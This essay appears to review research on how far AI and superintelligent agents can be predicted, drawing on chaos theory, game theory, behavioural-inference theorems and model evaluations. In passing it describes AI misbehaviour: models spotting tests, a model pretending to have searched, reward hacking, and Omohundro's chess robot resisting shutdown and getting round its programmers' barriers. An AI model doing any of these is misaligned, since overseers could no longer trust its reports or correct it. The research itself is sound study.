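Sotala accepts that such limits exist but sees no reason to think that humans are close to them. His main evidence is a forecasting tournament in which the best participants, known as superforecasters, predicted political events 300 days ahead more accurately than other participants did 100 days ahead. They probably did not do so by considering vastly more factors, since some divided only a few hours a day among many questions. Sotala also points out that predictability depends on the predictor. Weather forecasting, for example, was mostly guesswork until meteorologists developed better theories.

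If political events behaved like the temperature in the example, the formula for chaos implies that tripling the length of a forecast from 9.7 to about 29 days would require measurements 900 times as accurate. The superforecasters had no such advantage in information, and they even outperformed intelligence analysts who had access to classified data. The ordinary participants must therefore have been well short of any limit that chaos imposes, at least on the kinds of questions in the tournament. The result does not show how much further forecasts could improve beyond those of the superforecasters.

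Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discussed how much better forecasts could get in 2026, when AI forecasters had come close to the best humans. Daniel Reeves argued that they might soon reach a plateau. A 2010 study he co-authored found that prediction markets, where people bet on future events, beat simple statistical models by only 3% for sports and 6% for film revenues. Perhaps the simple models had already captured nearly everything that anyone could predict.

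The blog's author, who put the chance that AI would go far beyond top humans at about 70%, replied that sports leagues try to make results uncertain by using salary caps and other rules to keep teams evenly matched. In the same study, knowing the teams and their quality improved on a forecast from home advantage alone by only 0.8 percentage points, and the market added another 0.4. Skilled forecasters also beat simple guesses by much more in world politics than in sport.

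He then estimated the best possible AI forecaster by analogy with earlier advances, such as the improvement in chess since machines first beat the human champion. If a market gave a 50% chance to an event that later happened, the best AI would on average have given it 54%, 56% or 62%, depending on which of his three estimates is used. He admits that these rough estimates rely on "napkin-math". Even a 62% forecast would reduce the surprise when the event happened only from 1 bit to about 0.69 bits. An agent could forecast much better than any human and still be wrong about many things.

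If Lawrence is right, a superintelligence would control the world less completely than Deep Blue controls a game against an amateur. We could also predict less from its goals, as in the earlier example of four goals, where the outcome matched the goal only half the time. But the extra uncertainty comes from the world, and a weaker agent with the same goal would usually leave us at least as uncertain.

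An agent can also control things it cannot forecast far ahead. If it could measure the temperature to within 0.1 degrees and correct it every day, the error would never exceed about 0.14 degrees, even though the agent could not forecast the weather outside a month ahead. A driver in gusty wind also stays on the road by making constant corrections. Lawrence's argument applies well to an agent that has to fix a long plan in advance, but it is much weaker against one that can make corrections as it goes.

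### "Dual Computational Horizons"

*Dual Computational Horizons* (Ganguly, 2025) combines chaos with Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which states that any consistent set of axioms that a computer could list and that is rich enough for arithmetic leaves some statements neither provable nor refutable. Ganguly's main claim is that a reasoning agent cannot calculate, for every chaotic environment, how far ahead it can predict accurately. If he is right, a superintelligence would not always know how far ahead it could trust its own predictions.

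The paper gives only a sketch of a proof, with a serious gap. The paper argues that the agent would have to simulate the environment without limit to check its predictions, and would therefore run into the halting problem. But the paper's own inequality implies that in a chaotic system the error must exceed any fixed tolerance by time T. An agent that knows how fast errors grow therefore knows when its forecast must fail, and does not have to simulate forever. The claim might still be true, since it may be impossible to work out the growth rate for every system, but a proof would have to show that this is impossible.

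For particular systems, the agent can sometimes calculate exactly how far ahead it can forecast. One example is a process that repeatedly doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part. This process is chaotic, and an error in the starting number doubles at every step. If the agent knows the starting number to within 2⁻⁵⁰ and tolerates an error of 2⁻¹⁰, it can forecast 40 steps ahead. As with Rice's theorem, many individual cases are easy even though no method works for all of them.

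Ganguly acknowledges that he offers no new results about incompleteness or chaos. He suggests that such limits may cause language models to make more errors in long chains of reasoning, but describes this as an illustration and gives no evidence for it. The paper adds little to the case for inherent unpredictability. Its main claim is about how well an agent can judge its own forecasts, and would apply equally to a program that predicts the weather. The claim gives no reason to think that other people would find the agent's decisions harder to predict.

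### Forecasts that falsify themselves

Unlike a storm, a person who learns of a prediction can decide to prove it wrong. A very simple program can also contradict predictions about its output, as the one in Legg's proof does. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016) show in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* that a predictor asked which output of such a program is more likely can be consistent only if it answers at random with equal probabilities, which gives each output a probability of 50%.

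The program is unpredictable only to a predictor whose answer it receives. Someone else who sees that answer can predict the output perfectly, because it will be the opposite. A forecaster who keeps the prediction from the program can also be right.

A public forecast may still come true if people's reaction varies gradually with the forecast. Suppose a radio station forecasts that x% of drivers will use a bridge, and drivers avoid the bridge if they expect it to be busy, so that 80 − x/2% actually use it. A forecast of 70% would be wrong, because only 45% would use the bridge, but a forecast of about 53% would be correct. To find that figure, the station has to take the drivers' reaction into account, which is difficult but possible. No public forecast can be correct for an opponent who has only two options and is determined to do the opposite of what is predicted.

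In the game of matching pennies, two players try to predict each other. A and B each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. A wins a dollar from B if the pennies match, and B wins a dollar from A if they do not. If B can predict that A will play heads, B plays tails and wins, so A has a reason to be unpredictable.

Suppose B plays heads with probability q. A's average winnings are 2q − 1 dollars from playing heads and 1 − 2q dollars from playing tails. A should therefore always play heads if q is above one half and always play tails if q is below it, and B will lose on average in both cases. If q is exactly one half, A gains nothing by predicting B. The same reasoning applies to A's choices, so the game has one equilibrium, in which both players choose at random with equal probabilities. Game theorists call this kind of random choice a mixed strategy. Each player can know the other's strategy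 perfectly and still have 1 bit of uncertainty about every move.

### Foster and Young's theorem

The statistician Dean Foster and the economist Peyton Young proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* (2001) that in some games rational players cannot learn even the probabilities of each other's actions.

In a modified version of matching pennies, the players win and lose snacks and drinks, such as an ice cream cone or a bag of chips. Each player knows how much they like each prize but not how much the other player does. They play once a day and can learn about each other only by watching what the other does.

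In the simple case where the players care only about the current round, the argument has three parts. Suppose that both players predict well. If either of them were certain to play heads, say, the other would know it and choose a definite reply, and whoever was going to lose would then want to switch. So at least one player must choose at random. But a perfectly rational player does so only if heads and tails are worth exactly the same to them. Suppose that after ten rounds B thinks A will play heads with probability 0.127. B will choose at random only if:

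0.127 u(HH) + 0.873 u(TH) = 0.127 u(HT) + 0.873 u(TT)

Here u(HT), for example, is the value to B when A plays heads and B plays tails. If these values were drawn at random from a continuous range before the game began, the probability that the two sides of the equation are exactly equal is zero, just as a randomly thrown dart has zero probability of hitting one exact point. So in every round at least one player is predicting badly.

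The full theorem also covers players who plan ahead, which makes the proof much harder. It applies to two-player games in which one side's gain is the other's loss and every equilibrium requires both players to choose randomly among all their actions. Small random changes to the payoffs, made once before play begins, leave each player unsure what the other wants. With probability one, at least one player then never learns to predict the other, however they learn. According to a draft of the paper, predictions are bad in "almost every time period", but according to the published abstract, they are bad only for "a positive fraction of the time".

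Rational agents cannot learn to predict one another in this case, but the result depends on perfect rationality. A perfectly rational player who notices that heads is worth a trillionth of a cent more than tails has to play heads every time. If the changes to the payoffs are small, two players who ignored such differences and tossed fair coins would do almost as well, and could easily learn each other's probabilities. Foster and Young also note that an outside observer may find regularities in the players' average behaviour. With some simple methods of learning, the long-run frequencies of heads and tails approach the equilibrium of the game even though the players keep predicting each other wrongly.

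*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) constructs a large class of agents that learn to predict each other. The agents consult an oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. Like the predictor facing the contrary program, the oracle may answer at random when no definite answer would be correct. In repeated matching pennies, agents that care mostly about the current round come to play heads and tails with nearly equal probabilities, and learn to expect this of each other.

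Wyeth and colleagues explain why this does not contradict Foster and Young. Their agents cannot have payoffs that differ by arbitrary real numbers, and the oracle can adjust its answers so that two options have exactly the same value. Nobody could build such an agent as described. A program can approximate the oracle more and more closely, but it cannot compute how close it has come. The construction still shows that rational agents can predict one another without logical contradiction.

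Neither result requires one player to be smarter than the other. In matching pennies, a person who chooses each move by tossing a fair coin will break even on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence. A superintelligence can hide its next move in such a game just as completely as that person can.

### Many agents adapting at once

The real world contains many agents who react to each other. In *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative*, Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) imagine a Friday evening in San Francisco in 2027. Three competing AI systems make false restaurant bookings to secure tables for their users. The restaurants' own AI systems respond by overbooking, and pricing programs raise prices to match the apparent demand. Each system does what its designers asked, but hundreds of people cannot get a meal even though supposedly full restaurants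 have empty tables.

Trivedi and colleagues argue that a system which learns from past data will often undermine itself, because the more aggressively it exploits a pattern in other agents' behaviour, the more reason they have to change that behaviour. They doubt that better prediction would solve the problem, for three reasons. A powerful system creates new situations, so it has no data about them. Other agents may react to its predictions. The number of combinations of the agents' choices quickly becomes unmanageable as agents are added. If each agent has 10 options, 5 agents have 100,000 combinations and 20 agents have 10²⁰.

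The paper's case rests on examples and theory, and it does not test how well a very capable system could forecast the reactions. The combinations also matter less if most of them lead to similar results, as the paths of air molecules do. The paper itself describes the ways people, institutions and programs adapt as "uncertain in detail but predictable in kind". Someone who had seen airlines sell more tickets than seats could have guessed that restaurants would overbook in response to false bookings, without knowing which restaurants or how many tables.

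This kind of uncertainty would remain even if we knew everything about how a superintelligence came to exist, because other agents react after it starts to act. But it comes from the number of agents and their ability to adapt, so human traders in a stock market create the same problem for each other. Trivedi and colleagues suggest that greater capability makes it worse, because more capable systems exploit patterns more deeply and so provoke sharper reactions. That seems plausible when the other agents can respond. If one superintelligence were far ahead of everyone else, they might not notice what it was doing or might be unable to respond, and its own goals would then matter more.

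### What greater intelligence adds

None of these limits is specific to superintelligence. Rice's theorem and computational irreducibility apply to software whether or not it is intelligent, and chaos applies to the weather as much as to anything an agent does. Reacting to a forecast requires the ability to learn of it and change course, which people have and a program of a few lines can also have.

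Intelligence does matter when the forecast is kept secret. The contrary program can only falsify a forecast it receives, so secrecy is enough to defeat it. A superintelligence might infer the secret forecast from what the forecaster knows and how people usually reason. For example, a guard who changes his route each night to surprise burglars may think his choices are random, but an intruder with a good enough model of him could predict them and come when he is elsewhere. The guard's forecast of where the intruder will appear would then be wrong because the intruder is smarter than he is.

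This advantage helps only an agent that gains from surprising the forecaster. A superintelligence that wanted to cure a disease would have no reason to fail just because somebody had predicted its success. Even in a contest, the weaker side can partly protect itself. If the guard chooses his route by rolling dice that the intruder cannot see, the intruder cannot work out where the guard is going, however intelligent it is.

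## Predicting an AI system's choices from its past behaviour

People usually try to predict an AI system's choices by watching how it behaves. Developers observe it in tests, then release it into circumstances that the tests did not cover. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in June 2025, works out how much this observed behaviour can reveal.

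The observer in the paper sees what the system decides and what happens next, including how well each decision served the system's goal. The system's internal model, meaning its beliefs about what causes what, is hidden. After the environment changes, the observer has to predict what the system will choose.

The paper represents both the environment and the system's beliefs as structural causal models. Such a model gives each variable a rule that sets its value from other variables and hidden factors. In a model of a garden, one rule might make the lawn wet if it rains or the sprinkler is on, and another might turn the sprinkler on in dry weather. An intervention replaces one rule with a fixed value and leaves the others alone. If somebody jams the sprinkler on, it no longer depends on the weather, but the lawn still depends on the sprinkler.

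To infer the system's beliefs from the record, an observer must assume that the system has accurate beliefs about the effects of its decisions in the familiar environment, and that it always chooses the decision that is best according to its internal model. Many internal models may fit the same record, so the observer has to consider all of them. The system is weakly predictable if every model that fits rules out the same decision, and strongly predictable if the same decision is best under all of them.

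### A choice between two treatments

In the paper's example, an AI system chooses between two treatments, A and B. A patient's blood pressure is in one of two states, 0 or 1. Patients fall into five equally common types, but nobody can tell which type a patient is.

| Type of patient | Blood pressure | Does A work? | Does B work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | State 1 | No | Yes |
| 2 | State 0 | No | Yes |
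| 3 | State 0 | Yes | No |
| 4 | State 1 | Yes | Yes |
| 5 | State 0 | No | No |

The system and the observer both know how often each treatment works in each state. Suppose all patients now start taking another drug that puts their blood pressure in state 1. The record still applies to the 40% of patients who were in that state anyway. Among them, A works for half (20% of all patients) and B works for everyone (40%). Nobody has seen how the other 60% respond to either treatment in state 1, so A might work for anywhere from 20% to 80% of all patients, and B for 40% to 100%.

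The paper constructs two internal models that fit the record perfectly, so the observer cannot tell which one the system has. In one, A would now work for 20% of patients and B for 80%, so the system would choose B. In the other, A would work for 80% and B for 40%, so it would choose A.

The preference gap between two decisions is the expected utility of one minus that of the other, according to the system's own model. Utility runs from 0 to 1, so the gap lies between −1 and 1. In the example, B's gap over A could be as low as 0.4 − 0.8 = −0.4, and A's gap over B could be as low as 0.2 − 1 = −0.8. The observer could rule out a treatment only if the other treatment's lowest possible gap were above zero, so neither can be ruled out here. The observer has still learned something from the record, since without it both lowest possible gaps would be −1.

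The main theorem covers any intervention that fixes some variables at known values. If the system has no other information about the case, the observer can rule out decision x in favour of decision y when:

s(y) > s(x) + 1 − p(x)

Here p(x) is the share of recorded cases of x in which the variables already had their new values. The quantity s is a decision's average utility over all its recorded cases, counting the cases in which the variables had other values as zero. So y at its worst has to beat x at its best. The condition is exact, because whenever it fails, two internal models fit the record and disagree about which decision is better. (If the system also sees something like the patient's age, both sides need an adjustment for how common that age might be in the new environment.)

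In the example, B's recorded advantage in state 1 is 0.2, far less than the 0.6 of cases that the record does not cover. Suppose instead that 90% of patients had already been in state 1, and that B had worked there for 60% of all patients and A for 30%. In the new environment, B would then work for at least 60% and A for at most 40%, so the system would choose B. Because there are only two options, ruling out A is enough for strong predictability.

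### What the observer would need to know

Other theorems in the paper show how the answer changes with the observer's knowledge. If researchers have already run trials that fixed some of the variables, and the system's beliefs about those trials are accurate too, the observer can use the tightest bound from any of them. If the observer knows only that something about blood pressure will be different, no record, however long, can rule out any decision. Data about the new patients can help, but not enough in this example.

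| What the observer assumes | Lowest possible gap, B over A | Lowest possible gap, A over B |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone will be in state 1, and the system's beliefs match the record exactly | −0.40 | −0.80 |
| The same, but its beliefs may differ slightly from the record | −0.55 | −0.88 |
| The same as the first row, but its goal only roughly matches recovery | −0.64 | −0.82 |
| Blood pressure will change in an unknown way | −1 | −1 |
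| The same, but 90% of the new patients will be in state 1 | −0.55 | −1 |

The third row assumes that at least 90% of patient recoveries count as successes under the system's real goal. Without a link of this kind between the real goal and the one the observer can measure, the record provides no information about the system's choices in a new environment.

Access to the system's internal model would help an observer most. An observer who could read it would see that the system expects B to work for 80% of patients and A for 20%, and would know that it will choose B. Partial knowledge of causes also tightens the bounds. For example, the observer might know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and recovery after adjusting for some recorded variable.

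Some beliefs stay hidden even in the familiar environment. One common test of fairness asks whether a person would have fared equally well as a member of another group. The paper proves that behaviour alone can never show that a system believes its decision fails this test, or that it believes the decision comes close to passing. Beliefs about harm are easier to bound. In the example, the system may believe that B fails where A would have worked for anything from none to 40% of patients. (The paper's printed formula for harm has a slip, since it implies that two treatments that always work would harm everybody, but it gives the right range here.)

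These are worst-case results, and a forecaster can often do better. If an observer had good reason to be 95% confident that the system had the first internal model, they could be 95% confident that it would choose B, even though it would not count as weakly predictable. But the theorems assume unlimited data and an environment without feedback loops, so an observer with a few hundred cases would have wider bounds.

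The theorems do not depend on the system being smarter than the observer. The medical system has two options and could be a very simple program. The bounds do rely on the system having accurate beliefs and choosing well by its own standards, so a less competent system, which notices only large differences between treatments, would be harder to predict.

### Predicting larger models from smaller ones

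Real language models rarely come with a list of variables and rules, so researchers have measured how predictable they are in practice. Developers want to know what a large model will be able to do before they pay to train it. They can forecast fairly well how accurately it will predict text, but its scores on particular tasks are harder to forecast. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reviewed existing data and found that task scores closely followed a straight-line trend in only 39% of cases, and that apparently harmless changes to an experiment could change the trend completely.

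Some of this irregularity comes from the forecasting method. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) extrapolates using a neural network trained on the past progress of publicly available models, without assuming that scores follow any particular curve. Across 66 tasks, the network's average error was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard curve, and it also worked on families of models it had not been trained on. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), an overview of this field, describes evidence that models which predict text equally well end up with the same capabilities, even ones nobody could have named in advance. That would be surprising if capabilities appeared at random.

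A language model can also forecast how other AI systems will perform on tests. In *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026) asked Claude Opus 5.5 whether various systems would answer each question on a test correctly. On seven tests, its estimates explained 50% to 89% of the differences in accuracy between systems. But those tests and systems came out before Claude's training data ended, so that data may have included the results. On eight newer tests, when Claude saw no sample questions, its estimates ranked the systems little better than their release dates did.

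### Forecasts of misbehaviour, checked after release

An average score does not show how often a system will deceive its users. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, tried to forecast such rates at OpenAI before a new model's release. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details, deleted the last reply, and had the new model write a replacement. They counted how often the replacements showed each of 20 kinds of misbehaviour, then repeated the count in real use after the release.

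When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation correctly predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. OpenAI's usual tests, which use prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, were right 54% of the time. Both figures cover only the categories where the researchers could compare the two methods. Across 60 forecasts for three models, the predicted and actual rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

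That correlation is less impressive than it looks, because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, assuming that each rate would stay the same was about as accurate overall as the simulation, but the simulation was more accurate in 8 of 11 categories where rates had changed. It also greatly underestimated how often the new model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had done a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and found 35.2, about 21 times as many.

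Most of the large errors came from differences between the simulated and real environments, such as how tools responded. If the simulation had matched the real environment perfectly, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. As in the medical example, the forecasters had a good record of behaviour, but in surroundings that differed slightly from the real ones. The method works best for common failures, because a million simulated conversations have only about a 10% chance of including a failure that happens once in ten million.

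Another obstacle is that a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether records of its own work came from tests or real use, it labelled at least 98.9% of the ordinary test records as tests, but only about 5% of the real conversations. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI's November 2026 system card reported more signs of test awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in its predecessor, which weakens any inference from tests to ordinary use.

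### Asking the model to explain itself

An observer who cannot read the internal model might ask the system about it. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measured whether the answers help. They gave 18 language models questions such as whether a patient has heart disease, and asked each model to explain its answer. Other models then predicted how the first model would answer a similar question, for instance about an older patient, both with and without the explanation. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation achieved:

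gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 70% to 79%, the gain would be 30%, because 9 of the possible 30 percentage points would have been gained. The actual gains ranged from 11% to 37%. A model's own explanations helped slightly more than explanations from a different model that had given the same answer, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. This suggests that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

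However, between 5% and 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 chose to let a car kill four men rather than swerve and kill four women, and its explanation cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it chose to swerve, contrary to that principle.

In *Would this change your answer?* (2026), by contrast, explanations from two ordinary models did not help predictors. Training the models to explain themselves helped weak predictors but made strong ones worse, because the trained models made confident, specific claims that were often false. These results may differ from those of Mayne and colleagues because the tasks were different. Until someone tests that, it would be unwise to rely on explanations for a new kind of task.

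Even a good explanation rarely identifies a single output when a model writes freely. *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of an explanation that narrows the possible summaries of a news story to those that mention the opening ceremony. This is close to weak predictability, because the explanation rules out some summaries but leaves many others possible.

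Mayne and colleagues also found a limit that no explanation could remove. If a model answers the same question differently on different occasions, even a predictor that always picks the model's most likely answer will sometimes be wrong. For Qwen3-32B, such a predictor would achieve a gain of about 78%, compared with the 36% that explanations achieved. For Gemma-3-27B, the limit was 91%. Inconsistency therefore caused some of the shortfall, but more than half of it had some other cause.

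### When failures are inconsistent

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked whether capable models will fail by consistently pursuing the wrong aim or by behaving erratically. They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and divided its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error in the model's average answer, and variance measures how much its answers differ from one another. Error-incoherence is the share of the total error that comes from variance.

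Suppose two systems each fail 20% of the time on 100 pass-or-fail tests. One fails the same 20 tests on every attempt. Its error is all bias, so its error-incoherence is 0%. The other has a 20% chance of failing each test on each attempt. Its error of 0.20 consists of 0.04 from bias and 0.16 from variance, so its error-incoherence is 80%. A forecaster with a long record can predict every result of the first system, but still faces about 0.72 bits of uncertainty on each test of the second, however long the record is.

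Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Errors became more incoherent as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Models usually reason for longer on harder questions, so the researchers also compared different attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than usual were again more incoherent, although about as accurate as the others.

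The effect of size was mixed. Larger Qwen3 models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, although that trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn the right aim sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

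Averaging several answers reduces the variance in proportion to their number, so an average of 32 answers has about one thirty-second of the variance of a single answer. This works for exam questions but helps little once an agent has deleted a file or sent a payment.

Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper predicts that failures of advanced AI will look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. In a LessWrong post, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the user RobertM objected that incoherence is only a share of a model's error, so a model with tiny errors could be very incoherent and still pursue its goals competently. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, replied that a model with so little bias would put people in a much better position. He also expects measurements like the paper's to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments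 do.

RobertM's point matters for prediction too, because a forecaster's uncertainty depends on the amount of variance. If a larger model's error fell from 0.20 to 0.05 while its incoherence rose from 50% to 80%, its variance would fall from 0.10 to 0.04, and its results would be easier to predict. The reply about bias is reasonable for the paper's tasks, which have clear right answers. It is weaker for a system trained towards the wrong goal, which could do very well by the standard used in training. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that this kind of bias could come to dominate.

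*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measured the reliability of 15 models on two benchmarks, including whether an agent behaves the same way each time and whether its failures are predictable. It found that recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability.

A strong chess program can make surprising moves even when the result of the game is easy to predict. Such surprises are not incoherence. Error-incoherence measures variation in results, so a player who always won, each time in a new way, would have no error and no variance. With an erratic system, the result is also hard to predict, and knowing the system's goal does not help much.

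### Missing information about the agent

The observer in the medical example lacks a fact about a system that already exists. What the system believes does not depend on any future event, so waiting would not help unless somebody examined the system or watched it in more varied conditions. This distinguishes the problem from an intervening variable such as who builds a superintelligence or when, which future events will settle.

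Language models usually use random numbers to generate text, so their answers to the same question can vary. Someone who had the model, the exact input and those numbers could in principle reproduce an answer. A forecaster who lacks this information is uncertain about weak models as well as strong ones.

Complete information about a system, including its internal model, would remove much of the uncertainty about its choices for anyone able to use it. A superintelligence might have an internal model too large or strange for any human to read, in which case its intelligence would itself make prediction harder. The theorems and experiments do not test that possibility, and the uncertainty they measure exists even for a program that chooses between two pills.

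## Predicting a superintelligence from its goals

No one has observed a superintelligence, so anyone predicting its behaviour today has to start from its goals. Bostrom took this approach in his 1998 reply to Vinge. He predicted that a superintelligence would colonise space, with its colonies spreading in a growing sphere at a large fraction of the speed of light. He also predicted that if several independent agents were competing, economic rationality would make some of their behaviour predictable.

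The first prediction gives the shape and rough speed of the expansion but doesn't specify what the colonists will build. At half the speed of light, the expansion would cross the Milky Way, about 100,000 light years wide, in some 200,000 years. Bostrom thought that forecasters could predict more if they knew the superintelligence's values.

### The track hypothesis

Bostrom reasoned that the people who build a superintelligence can influence its values, and that its technology will then let it reshape the world to fit them. Each value that might plausibly end up in charge therefore defines an end state, the arrangement of the world that satisfies it best. His track hypothesis is that events will start along one of a few tracks, each leading to one of these end states, and will then follow it to the end. (This would be a form of lock-in, a state of the world that is very unlikely to change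 once reached.)

Bostrom had illustrated the idea a year earlier with a story he called somewhat ludicrous. In *Attractors and Values* (Bostrom, 1997), every civilisation like ours produces one of two religions, A or B, with roughly equal probability. Whichever appears takes over the Earth and then fills space with whatever it values most, such as giant centrifuges spinning trillions of copies of a prayer. A forecaster has 1 bit of uncertainty about the end state until the religion appears and none afterwards, although the timing and details may vary.

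The same message lists six candidates for the real future, including the greatest total pleasure, the average of what present humans would want to want, maximal reproduction and annihilation. If all six were equally likely, the forecaster would face about 2.6 bits of uncertainty, all of it about whose goals the first superintelligence has. Those goals are an intervening variable, so a complete account of how the agent came to exist would remove that uncertainty, as in the earlier example where the goal always decides the outcome. Greater intelligence in the agent would even make forecasting easier, because a more capable agent is more likely to reach its end state.

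The hypothesis depends on there being only a few possible end states, which Bostrom made conditional on influential agents sharing a small number of basic desires. If two groups with different values controlled a superintelligence together, they might divide the galaxies equally, 70 to 30, or in any other proportion, so the number of possible end states would have no natural limit.

We may also know the goal and still know little about the result. Bostrom conceded in 1998 that it might be hard to work out which physical structure would contain the most pleasure. It could be one enormous mind or a vast number of tiny ones. A bounded predictor who could not do the calculation could not find the answer in the project's history either. The predictor could still rule out a universe full of paperclips, but some inherent unpredictability remains even if the track hypothesis is true.

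### Design, inheritance and shared means

A forecaster cannot infer an agent's goals from its intelligence. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, the claim that how intelligent an agent is places almost no limit, in principle, on what it might ultimately want. For example, a superintelligence might want only to count the grains of sand on a beach. Bostrom still describes three ways to predict what such an agent would do.

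The first way to predict a superintelligence's behavior is from its design. If the builders can give the agent a stable goal of their choosing, we can predict that it will pursue that goal. We may be able to predict this even before the agent exists, if we know who will build it and what they want.

The second is through inheritance. If engineers made a superintelligence by copying a human brain into a computer and then improving the copy, it might keep the motives of the person they copied. Bostrom warns that the copying or the later improvements could easily corrupt those motives.

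The third method requires no detailed knowledge of the final goal. Some things, such as resources, are useful for so many purposes that we can expect most agents to want them. These are called convergent instrumental goals. Bostrom thinks this method works better for more intelligent agents, since they are more likely to notice what would be useful.

Prediction by design fails if training produces a different goal from the one the builders intended. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad 2026) describes several simple systems in which this happened. One earned rewards for keeping the number of visibly dry tomato plants low, and learned to put a bucket over its head so that it couldn't see them. Another learned to open chests with keys, but also came to value the keys themselves. When researchers put it somewhere with plenty of keys, it collected them and ignored the chests.

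Thorstad doubts that such mistakes will become catastrophic, because systems trained on most of human knowledge understand instructions far better. He asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It refused to give everyone tumours to speed up the research. The answer shows that the model knew what people would find acceptable, but it is weak evidence about what an agent with the power to act would do, and it comes from a system far short of superintelligence.

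An agent with an unintended goal would be easier to predict than one with no stable goal. If training gives an agent the wrong goal, someone who examined the agent well enough could discover that goal and revise the forecast. But if the agent wants different things from one day to the next, there is no stable goal to discover. Its behaviour would resemble the erratic failures that Hägele and colleagues measured in language models, and all three methods would work badly.

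### Inferring behaviour without knowing the final goal

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro made the case for convergent instrumental goals at a conference in 2008. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) uses "drives" to mean tendencies that sufficiently advanced AI systems will have unless something explicitly counteracts them. In the accompanying lecture, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), his example was a robot whose only goal was to play chess. The robot would try to stop people from unplugging it, because it couldn't play while switched off. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire more resources. If its programmers put up barriers to keep it from changing its own code, it would treat their barriers as problems to solve.

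Bostrom's list of convergent instrumental goals is similar: self-preservation, keeping the same final goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources.

A small calculation shows how a forecaster can use such a list. Suppose an agent has ten years to work and starts with machines that can do one unit of work a year. We know that it wants to calculate digits of pi, make paperclips or test drugs, but not which. In any year it can either do this work or build more machines, which doubles its capacity. If it spends the first k years building, the total work it completes is:

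work = (10 − k) × 2ᵏ

| Years spent building machines | Units of work completed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 4 | 96 |
| 8 | 512 |
| 9 | 512 |

The agent's best plan is to build machines for eight or nine years, whichever of the three goals it has. If the goals are equally likely, we have about 1.6 bits of uncertainty about what it will finally produce and none about how it will spend the first eight years. This reverses the pattern in chess, because we can predict an intermediate stage but not the end.

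The forecast depends on the deadline. An agent with two years to work gains nothing by spending one of them building, and an agent with only one year would have no time left for the work. The philosopher Gallow points out in *Instrumental Divergence* that an agent that wants only to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources first, because hoarding would delay the milk. The building example also measures success in units of work, which does not suit every goal. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs a general account of what it means to promote a goal.

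Modest goals don't always lead to modest behaviour. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could use more resources to check that there are 32, and then to check again. Each check adds less certainty than the last, but the agent would continue as long as checking had no relevant downside and nothing else served its goal better.

Bostrom defends the colonisation wave in the same way. A self-copying probe needs to be launched only once, and its copies can then spread from star to star. Even an agent that cares only about its home planet could use distant matter to build defences, or to build computers that work out how to use the planet better. He also considers an agent that cares less about things the further in the future they are. Such an agent would give little weight to resources gained in 100 million years, but equally little to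 the resources it would spend on sending another probe then, so it might never have a reason to stop.

An agent could be an exception if it wanted to leave other planets untouched or feared that remote colonies would become a threat. Bostrom also stresses that convergent goals do not make an agent's specific actions predictable. A superintelligence could gather resources by a method that nobody has thought of, perhaps using undiscovered physics.

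### Useful things that an agent may not pursue

In stating the instrumental convergence thesis, Bostrom infers that agents are likely to pursue something if it would be useful to them. Gallow objects that this does not follow. Being a billionaire would help him achieve many of his aims, but he is not likely to try to become one, because he values his time more than the money. A forecaster also has to consider what the agent would give up by trying, the chance of failure and what else the agent could do.

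Some people reply that the costs would be small for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a cost is something the agent does not want, so we can't call the costs small without knowing what the agent wants. He is right about costs such as breaking a promise or harming people, which matter only to an agent that cares about them. But time and energy spent on one project are unavailable for another whatever the agent wants, and a more capable agent could often get the same resources with less of both.

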